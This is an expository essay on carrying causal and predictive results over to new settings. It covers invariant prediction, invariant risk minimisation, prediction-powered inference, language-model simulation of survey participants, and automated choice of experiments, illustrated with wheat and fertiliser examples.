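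In a related argument, the political scientist Kevin Munger reasons that applying a result elsewhere requires knowledge of the target, which for any prediction lies in the future, and that nobody can have knowledge of the future. Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024) reply in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity* that even an ideal trial needs assumptions, such as that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, so needing assumptions about the future is no reason to give up. They add that results often go out of date because people adapt, as in the Lucas critique, and that researchers can study how this happens. For example, when American authorities published death rates from surgery, sicker patients seem to have fared worse, partly because hospitals had a reason to prefer healthier ones. Companies likewise adapt their AI models to well-known benchmarks, which changes what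 a high score means.

All of these replies accept that we need outside knowledge to carry a result over to a new setting. I think Deaton and Cartwright are right about that, but it's a reason to measure support factors during trials rather than to run fewer trials.

### Relations that hold everywhere

Data from several places can help show which mechanisms stay the same. For wheat, formula B (7 − 0.03 × nitrogen) works only where farmers set nitrogen at 100 minus 10 times the soil score. If farmers in a neighbouring region set it at 100 minus 5 times the soil score, the relation there becomes 12 − 0.08 × nitrogen, while formula A, which uses both soil and nitrogen, fits both regions. A relation that holds across such changes is a good candidate for structure.

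Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a method. It requires data from at least two environments, such as regions, years or laboratory conditions:

1. For every possible set of candidate causes, fit a formula that predicts the outcome from those variables.
2. Test whether the same formula, with the same spread of errors, holds in all the environments.
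3. Discard the sets that fail.
4. Report only the variables that appear in every remaining set.

With soil and nitrogen as the candidates, there are four sets, including the empty one. Only the set with both variables passes, so the method reports both.

With tests at the 5 percent level, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every variable the method reports is a true direct cause. This is because the set of true direct causes passes its test at least 95 percent of the time. When it does, the method reports only variables from that set, since a variable must be in every set that passes to be reported.

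This guarantee assumes that the outcome responds to its causes in the same way in every environment. If the second region grew a different variety of wheat, even soil and nitrogen might fail the test. The basic version also assumes that no hidden variable affects both the outcome and its causes. However, nobody has to know what made the environments different.

The method is conservative and may identify no causes. With a single environment, the empty set passes the test, so no variable appears in every set that passes. Peters and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, adding environments never reduces the number of causes the method can identify. Testing every set is also slow, because each extra variable doubles the number of sets, and 30 variables give more than a billion.

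### Cows on beaches

In an image, the candidate causes would be pixels, and no single pixel makes something a cow. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The network can do well by recognising the background, and then fail on a cow at the beach. If cows stand on grass in 80 percent of the photographs from one country and 90 percent of those from another, the link between cows and grass is strong but unstable. Researchers usually shuffle the photographs together, which hides this difference between countries.

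Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train a network to summarise each image so that the same final step from summary to answer is best in every environment. They compare this to the theory of gravity, which became more credible because the same equations describe both apples and planets.

Finding such a summary exactly is hard, so they use a shortcut. Let Φ be the network's output and Rₑ its average error in environment e. Training minimises this sum over the environments:

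Σ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)²]

The first term rewards accuracy. The second penalizes the model when scaling all its outputs slightly up or down would reduce the error in some environment. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight.

In the experiment, a model had to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model using shape alone could get at most 75 percent right. Colour matched the label in 80 percent of images in one training environment, 90 percent in the other, and only 10 percent in the test environment.

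| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

This was impressive for a network that nobody had told to ignore colour, but later results were much less encouraging. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used a different colouring, giving each label two colours in a ratio of 60 to 40 in one environment and 40 to 60 in the other. The method did no better than ordinary training. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) switched which clue was stable in some of its tests, and the method failed most clearly when colour was the stable one. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proved that a network can come extremely close to the best possible score on the training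 objective while relying on unstable features for most test inputs. Such a network does worse than chance in environments different enough from those in training.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) traces some of these failures to the shortcut. True invariance requires the average outcome for any given network output to be the same in every environment. The penalty depends on only one number per environment, the average of the output times the error. Suppose a network outputs 1 and 2 equally often, and is 0.2 too high when it outputs 1 and 0.1 too low when it outputs 2. Since 1 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.1 = 0, the average is zero and there is no penalty, even though both outputs are wrong.

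In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who had helped develop the method, compared many methods for coping with new environments on image datasets and found that none did clearly better than carefully tuned ordinary training. The principle that structure stays the same across environments is still sound, but a network can satisfy it by accident when there are only a few training environments. For example, if colour had matched the label 80 percent of the time in both training environments, no method could have learned from those data that colour was the unstable clue.

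### Adding random actions

Researchers who control data collection can deliberately make the data more varied. A network trained on recordings of skilled drivers might predict that a car will move off when the car beside it does, because both drivers respond to the same green light. If some drivers occasionally act at random, the two cars' movements become less correlated.

Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, tested this in three simulated tasks where several agents had to cooperate, for example to pass each other in a narrow corridor. Ghosh replaced between 1 and 99 percent of their actions with random ones and used the recordings to infer which variables affect which. The more random the actions were, the closer the inferred causal diagram came to the true one. Networks trained on the more random data also predicted much better when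 the agents followed an unfamiliar, adversarial strategy, with errors up to about 100 times smaller. Ghosh recommends "small purposeful randomness", but the benefits kept growing until the agents were acting almost entirely at random. Acting that randomly could be dangerous in practice, and it can also destroy the cooperation the network is supposed to learn about.

The benefit came mostly from the training data, not the causal diagram. Among networks trained on equally random data, those with more accurate diagrams didn't predict better under the adversarial strategy, and networks without a diagram predicted just as well. The taxi network trained on random walks also seemed to benefit mostly from its data.

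Random actions didn't help when Ghosh rearranged the rooms. The typical error in a rearranged layout was 1.9 times the error in the original layout with 1 percent random actions, and 5.3 times with 99 percent. Part of this increase may reflect smaller errors in the original layout, but exploring that layout thoroughly still doesn't provide data about rooms it doesn't contain.

### Structure that the modeller supplies

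Recordings from a world where gravity has a strength of 1 can't show what would happen at 1.5, just as harvest records that stop at 100 kilograms of nitrogen can't show the effect of 200. But if we know that the force is proportional to gravity, the force at 1 determines the force at every other strength. More generally, Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure*, assume that a parameter θ enters the equations in this way:

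change in the system = θ × g(state) + h(state)

The network learns the functions g and h from data, while the modeller supplies the rule for combining them.

The experiments tested small networks, with about 9,000 parameters, on three simulated systems: charged particles on a ring, charged particles on a grid, and shallow water. The networks were also given some general physics, such as a channel through which energy can leave but not enter. One set of comparison networks lacked the rule for θ, and another had no supplied structure.

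| Test | Full structure | Without the rule for θ | No structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water: error when gravity rises from 1.0 to 1.5 | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.06 | 2,500 |
| Ring: runs that respond correctly to a reversed charge | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Grid: runs that respond correctly to a reversed charge | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Ring: runs that stay stable for 100 times the training length | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

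Size was no substitute for structure. Networks without it had up to 100 million parameters, and none responded reliably to a reversed charge.

Wang and colleagues also changed parameters for which they had supplied no rule, such as an exponent in the formula for water pressure. Errors grew by factors of 7 to about a billion, and disappeared or became much smaller when they supplied the missing rule. Without the rule, the network still gives an answer, with no sign that it is unreliable, although Wang and colleagues describe this as the network refusing the question. A modeller can use the theory to work out beforehand which changes the network can handle.

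Structure built into a model has to refer to the right variables. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, compared networks that predict the results of actions in simulated systems with 10 or 20 variables. A network with a separate mechanism for each observed variable predicted three steps ahead more accurately than the other networks in all 396 comparisons. Its advantage in avoiding unsafe actions was clearest for pairs of simultaneous actions, which were absent from the training data. When the same design had to learn its own internal variables, it usually did worse than the other networks, because an action on an internal variable didn't correspond to the intended action on a real one.

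Madapathi also withdrew an earlier claim that causal structure had made an agent 36 times safer. The network in that study had learned a causal diagram with no arrows. The test had only checked whether a network predicted that a variable set to a given value would have that value, including values outside the training range.

Supplied structure can also be wrong. For example, the energy channel that Wang and colleagues built can't represent a system that gains energy through it. When they gave a network the wrong general form for a system's energy, the network's best fit to the data was about 10,000 times worse, so a modeller would notice the mistake. But if the supplied rule for gravity were wrong only above 1, a modeller couldn't detect the error from recordings of a world with gravity of 1.

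## How can AI predictions be combined with new experiments?

If a supplied rule for gravity is wrong only above 1, a few measurements at 1.5 would reveal the mistake, but no number of recordings at 1 would. The same is true of mistakes a model learns from its data. Song and Cai (2027) prove in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* that, with hidden confounding, even the best predictor fitted to existing records can have an error under intervention that more records won't reduce. For formula B, which leaves out soil, this error is 1.5 tonnes per hectare when every farmer adds 30 kilograms of nitrogen.

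Experiments can correct such errors, but they are expensive, while making another thousand predictions with a fitted model costs almost nothing. Researchers can therefore use the model for most cases and run experiments on a few to find out how wrong it is.

### Correcting an average

Suppose the seed company wants to know what share of the region's fields will reach 5.5 tonnes per hectare. Its network gives a probability for each of 10,000 fields, and the probabilities average 0.60. Inspectors then pick 400 other fields at random from the same region and weigh their harvests.

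Let f be the network's prediction for a field, and let Y be 1 if the field reaches 5.5 tonnes and 0 if it doesn't. For every field, Y = f + (Y − f), so across the region:

average of Y = average of f + average of (Y − f)

The 10,000 predictions give a very good estimate of the first term on the right. The second term is the network's average error, which we can estimate from the 400 inspected fields. If the error on those fields averages −0.05, the corrected estimate is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55.

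The two samples are independent, so the variances of the two averages add up. If the predictions have a variance of 0.16 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is:

√(0.16/10,000 + 0.3²/400) ≈ 0.016

The standard error would be 0.025 with the 400 inspections alone, and the company would need more than 1,000 inspections to reduce it to 0.016. It would be only 0.004 with the predictions alone, but the 95 percent interval, from 0.592 to 0.608, would probably exclude the true share.

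Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended this method to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. As they acknowledge, survey statisticians already used the formula for averages. It needs no assumptions about how the model works. To test the method, they took datasets with known answers, hid most of the answers, and counted how many they had to reveal to reach a statistically significant conclusion:

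| Question | With predictions | Measurements alone |
|---|---|---|
| Do cells chemically modify the disordered parts of proteins more often? | 316 | 799 |
| Do more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms? | 189 | 449 |
| Did the Amazon lose forest between 2000 and 2015? | 21 | 35 |
| Is a yeast gene's typical activity above a set level? | 764 | 900 |

In every application, they found that treating the predictions as if they were measurements gave an interval that missed the true value.

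Bad predictions can make the estimate less precise. If the network's predictions had the same variance but no relation to the harvests, the standard error would be 0.032, which is higher than without the predictions. A later version of the method, *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023), multiplies the predictions by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen from the data. With a weight of 0, only the measurements count. But a small sample gives a poor estimate of the best weight. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result for bell-shaped data that the weighted method helps only if the correlation between predictions and outcomes is above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.2 for 27 measurements.

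### Which cases to measure

The measured cases must come from the population the claim is about. Suppose the company uses formula B, inspects 400 ordinary fields, and finds an average error of zero. If it then predicts harvests after the government's order, it will make no correction, and its predictions will be 1.5 tonnes too low. But if the company adds the extra nitrogen to a few randomly chosen fields, it will find an average error of about 1.5 tonnes and can correct the forecast for the whole region.

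This corrects formula B's average for one order, but it doesn't turn B into formula A. If the government asked for 60 extra kilograms instead of 30, the error would be 3 tonnes, and the company would need a new trial.

A badly chosen sample can also make the correction fail within a single population. Song and colleagues used house prices at 46,418 locations and predictions from satellite images. When they made expensive houses more likely to have a recorded price, every method gave biased results, including the one that used only the recorded prices.

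Another mistake is to measure the model's error on the cases used to fit it, where the error is usually smaller. Song and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 houses and then used half of those houses to correct it. Their 90 percent intervals were about a third as wide as those from measurements alone, but for three of the four quantities, the intervals contained the true value only about half the time. When they trained the model on separate data, the intervals contained the true value about 90 percent of the time.

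Researchers without a separately trained model can use cross-prediction, which Zrnic and Candès (2023) introduced in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*. They divide the measured cases into, say, five parts, train a model on four, predict the fifth, and repeat until every case has a prediction from a model that never trained on it. This makes good use of scarce data, but it can't make a weak model informative. When Song and colleagues predicted house prices from only three variables, their intervals were no narrower than those from measurements alone, and sometimes wider.

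### Forecasts inside a randomised trial

A randomised trial gives an unbiased estimate of an effect, but random assignment may still produce unequal groups. In a farming trial, for example, one group may get better fields by chance. A model's forecasts can help correct for this imbalance.

Suppose the treated fields in a trial of extra nitrogen average 5.9 tonnes and the control fields 5.2. Before the trial, the company's network forecast what each field would yield without the extra nitrogen. These forecasts average 5.35 tonnes for the treated group and 5.25 for the control group, so the treated group seems to have had slightly better fields. The adjusted effect is:

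(5.9 − 5.2) − b × (5.35 − 5.25)

Here b is how much the harvest rises, on average, for each extra tonne in the forecast. If b is 1, the adjusted effect is 0.6 tonnes instead of 0.7.

The lottery doesn't depend on the forecasts, so the difference between the two groups' average forecasts is zero on average over all possible lotteries. Subtracting a fixed multiple, b, of this difference therefore can't bias the estimate, however inaccurate the forecasts are. In practice, researchers estimate b from the trial itself, which can introduce a small bias that disappears as the trial grows. If the forecasts are useless, b will be close to zero and the adjustment will barely change the estimate.

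The trial measures the effect of the extra nitrogen, so the network doesn't have to predict it correctly. The adjustment only requires accurate forecasts of harvests where farmers follow the usual advice, and Formula B provides these even though it is badly wrong about extra nitrogen.

If the treatment has the same effect on everyone, and r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, the adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimate by about 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, the company would need only 36 percent as many fields. Patients' outcomes are harder to predict. Schuler, Walsh and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment* that realistic forecasts would let clinical trials enroll 10 to 30 percent fewer patients. They worked for Unlearn.AI, a company that sells such forecasts, but the formula gives similar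 savings for correlations of about 0.3 to 0.55.

Forecasts from language models need more care. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (Ruan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations, based on a trial of depression apps, in which simply adding a language model's forecasts to a standard analysis gave confidence intervals that contained the true effect too rarely. Researchers often put a few participants' results in the prompt as examples, so the forecasts for everyone else depend on those participants. Ruan and colleagues average the forecasts over many random sets of examples and use only the part of each forecast that participants' recorded characteristics, such as age, don't already explain.

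### Correcting large records with a small trial

A trial may cover only some of the people we care about, while a hospital's records cover everyone but suffer from confounding. Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, combine the two:

1. Fit a model to the records that estimates, for each type of person, how much better treated people do than untreated people.
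2. In a trial that assigned treatment by a fair coin, multiply each treated participant's outcome by 2 and each untreated participant's by −2. For any type of person, the average of these numbers is an unbiased estimate of the true effect.
3. Fit a simple formula, such as a straight line, to the gap between these numbers and the model's estimates.
4. Add this correction to the model's estimates for everyone, including types of people who weren't in the trial.

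In their simulation, the true effect is 1 + 2x + 0.75x², where x is a measured characteristic, and hidden confounding adds x to the effect estimated from the records. For people with x = 3, the true effect is 13.75, but the estimate from the records is 16.75. The trial includes only people with x between −1 and 1. That range is too narrow to show the effect's curve clearly, but the curve can be estimated from the records, and the trial is needed only to estimate the bias, which is a straight line in x. The method recovered the effect reasonably well over the whole range from −3 to 3.

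If the bias were x³ instead, the best straight line within the trial would be 0.6x. This line would be off by at most 0.4 for anyone in the trial, so a small trial might not reveal a problem. But at x = 3, the line would remove only 1.8 of a bias of 27. The method therefore replaces the assumption that there is no hidden confounding with the assumption that its effect has a simple form. This assumption is weaker, because a bias of zero is also a straight line, but nobody can check it outside the trial's range.

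Kallus and colleagues also used data from a Tennessee trial that randomly assigned 4,218 pupils to small or regular classes. To make artificial records, they took most of the pupils in small classes and removed the better-scoring half, which made small classes look less useful or even harmful. They corrected these records with a small random sample of rural and inner-city pupils. Their estimates for the remaining pupils, including suburban ones, were more accurate than estimates from either source alone. However, removing the top half probably lowered the apparent benefit by a similar amount for most pupils, which is easy to correct, and real confounding may be less regular.

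### Simulated participants

Some researchers have tried to replace the people in an experiment with a language model. They might ask it to answer as a 35-year-old Democrat who goes to church twice a month, show it one version of a news story, and record its opinion. They repeat this with other descriptions and the other version of the story, then compare the average answers for the two versions.

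Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and had GPT-4 simulate them. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. An earlier version of the study, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues in *AI Forecasting*, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 can't simply have remembered those results.

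Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, found something similar for a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 human experts, and only 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

Predictions can correlate highly with the true effects and still be the wrong size. If the true effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and the predictions are 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is 1. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so someone who planned an experiment around a threefold overestimate would recruit a ninth of the people they needed.

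Simulations also do worse on some kinds of question. *The AI interviewer* describes work by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Models of gene activity also have trouble predicting the result of two interacting changes better than simply adding their separate effects.

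*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested predictions of experiments run in real settings instead of in surveys. According to *Simulating Public Opinion*, GPT-4 chose the right outcome about 78 percent of the time, but did worse on studies of gender and studies outside Western countries. These experiments were already published, so GPT-4 may have recalled some of the outcomes instead of predicting them.

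### What would count as validation?

Researchers disagree about when such results justify using simulated people in a new study. One common check is whether simulated answers resemble real ones. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes an experiment in which a team interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each one. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85 percent as well as people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later.

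*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) rejects this as a test of whether a model can predict experimental results, because a model can match people's responses without being able to predict how an intervention changes them. Suppose real people rate a policy 3.0 out of 5 on average, and 3.2 after reading an argument for it. A simulated group could match the full range of ratings among people who hadn't read the argument, yet its average could rise to 3.8 after reading it, or not change at all.

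That objection doesn't apply to Ashokkumar and colleagues' study, because they compared the effects themselves. But *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) argues that, even under optimistic conditions, partial evidence of this kind can't rule out systematic bias in a new study. Ashokkumar and colleagues' results give good reason to expect similar accuracy, on average, in another American survey experiment of the same sort, but much less reason to expect it for a change to a school system. In their second collection, of 15 very large experiments with 606 effects, the correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled experts.

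The name "GPT-4" also doesn't specify a complete method, because researchers choose the model, the wording of the prompt and the details they give about each person. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) warns about this freedom. Researchers can try many combinations and report only the best even more easily than with real experiments, because another 20 attempts cost almost nothing. Preregistering the model and the prompts would help too.

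Despite these objections, researchers can still use simulations to decide which experiments to run. If a team has 50 messages that might encourage vaccination and can test only five on real people, a predictor with a correlation of 0.85, or even much less, should help it choose. The real test will then show whether those five messages work.

### Mixing real and simulated people

In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) conclude that simulations cannot reliably replace people, and study designs that combine predictions with human data. Data from the real participants reveal the simulations' errors, as with the wheat fields.

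*Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to predict how every participant in an experiment would respond to both versions of the treatment. The method uses the participants' real answers to correct the average prediction for each version. It then combines the resulting estimates with a standard estimate made without language models, weighting them to minimise the variance of the combined estimate. If the language models don't help, the method falls back on the standard estimate.

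They tested this on small samples from completed experiments and used the full experiments to check how often the intervals were right. The intervals were about as reliable as standard ones. With 50 participants, the method reduced the variance by up to 30 percent, and it could use up to 20 percent fewer people to match the precision of a standard analysis of 75 participants. But in larger samples, it was only 2 to 3 percent better than a standard analysis that adjusts for participants' characteristics.

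The saving can be this small even when a model predicts effects with a correlation of 0.85, because that figure measures how well predictions track average effects across many experiments. The saving in one experiment depends on how well they track differences between individuals, which are much harder to predict. *This human study did not involve human subjects* similarly warns that statistical corrections may gain little when behaviour varies a lot.

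Suppose a team with $1,000 wants to estimate an average opinion. A real answer costs $2 and a simulated one costs 1 cent. The team could survey 500 people, or survey 475 and buy 5,000 simulated answers, including one for each person surveyed. If simulated and real answers have a correlation of 0.5 across individuals, the second plan is about as precise as surveying 610 people. If the correlation is 0.3, it is about as precise as surveying 517. Van Loon and Kanopka provide software that helps researchers divide their budgets between real and simulated answers.

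### Choosing the next experiment

So far the model has made an experiment cheaper or more precise. It can also help to decide which experiment to run. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring an experiment by how much it would be expected to reduce our uncertainty. If we give each candidate model a probability p, the uncertainty, or entropy, in bits is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is 1 bit when two models are equally probable and 0 when one is certain. The expected information gain of an experiment is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the experiment, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

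Suppose formulas A and B fit all the harvest records and seem equally likely. We can put extra nitrogen on one strip of a field and see whether it yields more than the strip beside it. Uneven ground makes the result uncertain, but more nitrogen makes the right answer easier to see:

| Experiment | Chance of a higher yield under A | Chance of a higher yield under B | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
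| No extra nitrogen | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 2 extra kilograms | 55% | 45% | 0.007 bits |
| 30 extra kilograms | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |

In the last row, a higher yield would raise the probability of A from 50 to 90 percent, and a lower yield would do the same for B. Either way the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53. Before we know which formula is right, a higher yield has a 50 percent chance in all three experiments, so their results are equally hard to predict. But we would learn nothing about the formulas from the first. An algorithm that chose experiments only by how uncertain their results were would not favor the third, and could waste experiments on random noise.

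Expected information gain uses the same likelihoods as the likelihood ratio between rival models, but averages over the possible results of an experiment that hasn't been run yet. It also works with dozens of models at once, and dividing it by each experiment's cost shows which one should provide the most information for the money.

The calculation covers only the models on the list. If too much fertilizer makes wheat fall over and neither formula allows for this, the calculation will give no value to an experiment for revealing it. It is therefore sensible to set aside part of the budget for experiments that the calculation doesn't favor, as the random interventions of Khanzadeh and colleagues showed.

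Agents that use several software tools face a similar choice, because they need to learn which tools affect which others. Song and Cai calculate how many trials this takes. If there are 20 real links and each trial of a link has a one-in-four chance of revealing it, 24 trials per link are enough to find all 20 with at least 95 percent probability. But their rule accepts a link after a single positive result, and the calculation doesn't limit how many false links are accepted this way.

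### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

In 2004 Ross King and colleagues described a robot that grew yeast with particular genes missing to work out which genes helped to make certain amino acids. In each cycle, a program listed the hypotheses that fit the results so far, chose an experiment to separate them, had the robot run it, and discarded the hypotheses that the result contradicted. In the team's tests, choosing experiments this way cost a third as much as always picking the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as picking at random, and it worked about as well as human scientists did.

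More recent laboratories search much larger spaces, usually to find something useful rather than to identify the right hypothesis. In 2025 a team at MIT led by Ju Li reported results from CRESt, a system that looks for better materials. CRESt uses scientific papers and earlier results to narrow down the possible recipes. It then applies Bayesian optimisation, which fits a model to the results so far and picks a recipe that is likely to be good or uncertain enough to be worth trying. Robots make and test the material, and CRESt updates the model with the results.

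Over three months, CRESt explored more than 900 recipes and ran 3,500 tests on catalysts for a fuel cell. The best catalyst, a mixture of eight elements, gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. This result is a measurement of a new material, so its value doesn't depend on whether the model understood any chemistry.

The comparison with palladium shows how good the catalyst is, but it doesn't show how well the AI chose experiments. Robots that tried 900 random recipes might also have found something much better than palladium. To measure the AI's contribution, researchers would have to compare it with a simpler search that used the same robots, ingredients and number of tests, as King's team did with yeast. They would also have to repeat the comparison several times, in case one search succeeded by luck.

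A search for the best recipe also mostly tests recipes that already look promising, so the fitted model may be accurate only for recipes similar to the best one. To find out why the eight elements work together, researchers would need to make some catalysts they expect to be worse, such as the same mixture with one element removed.
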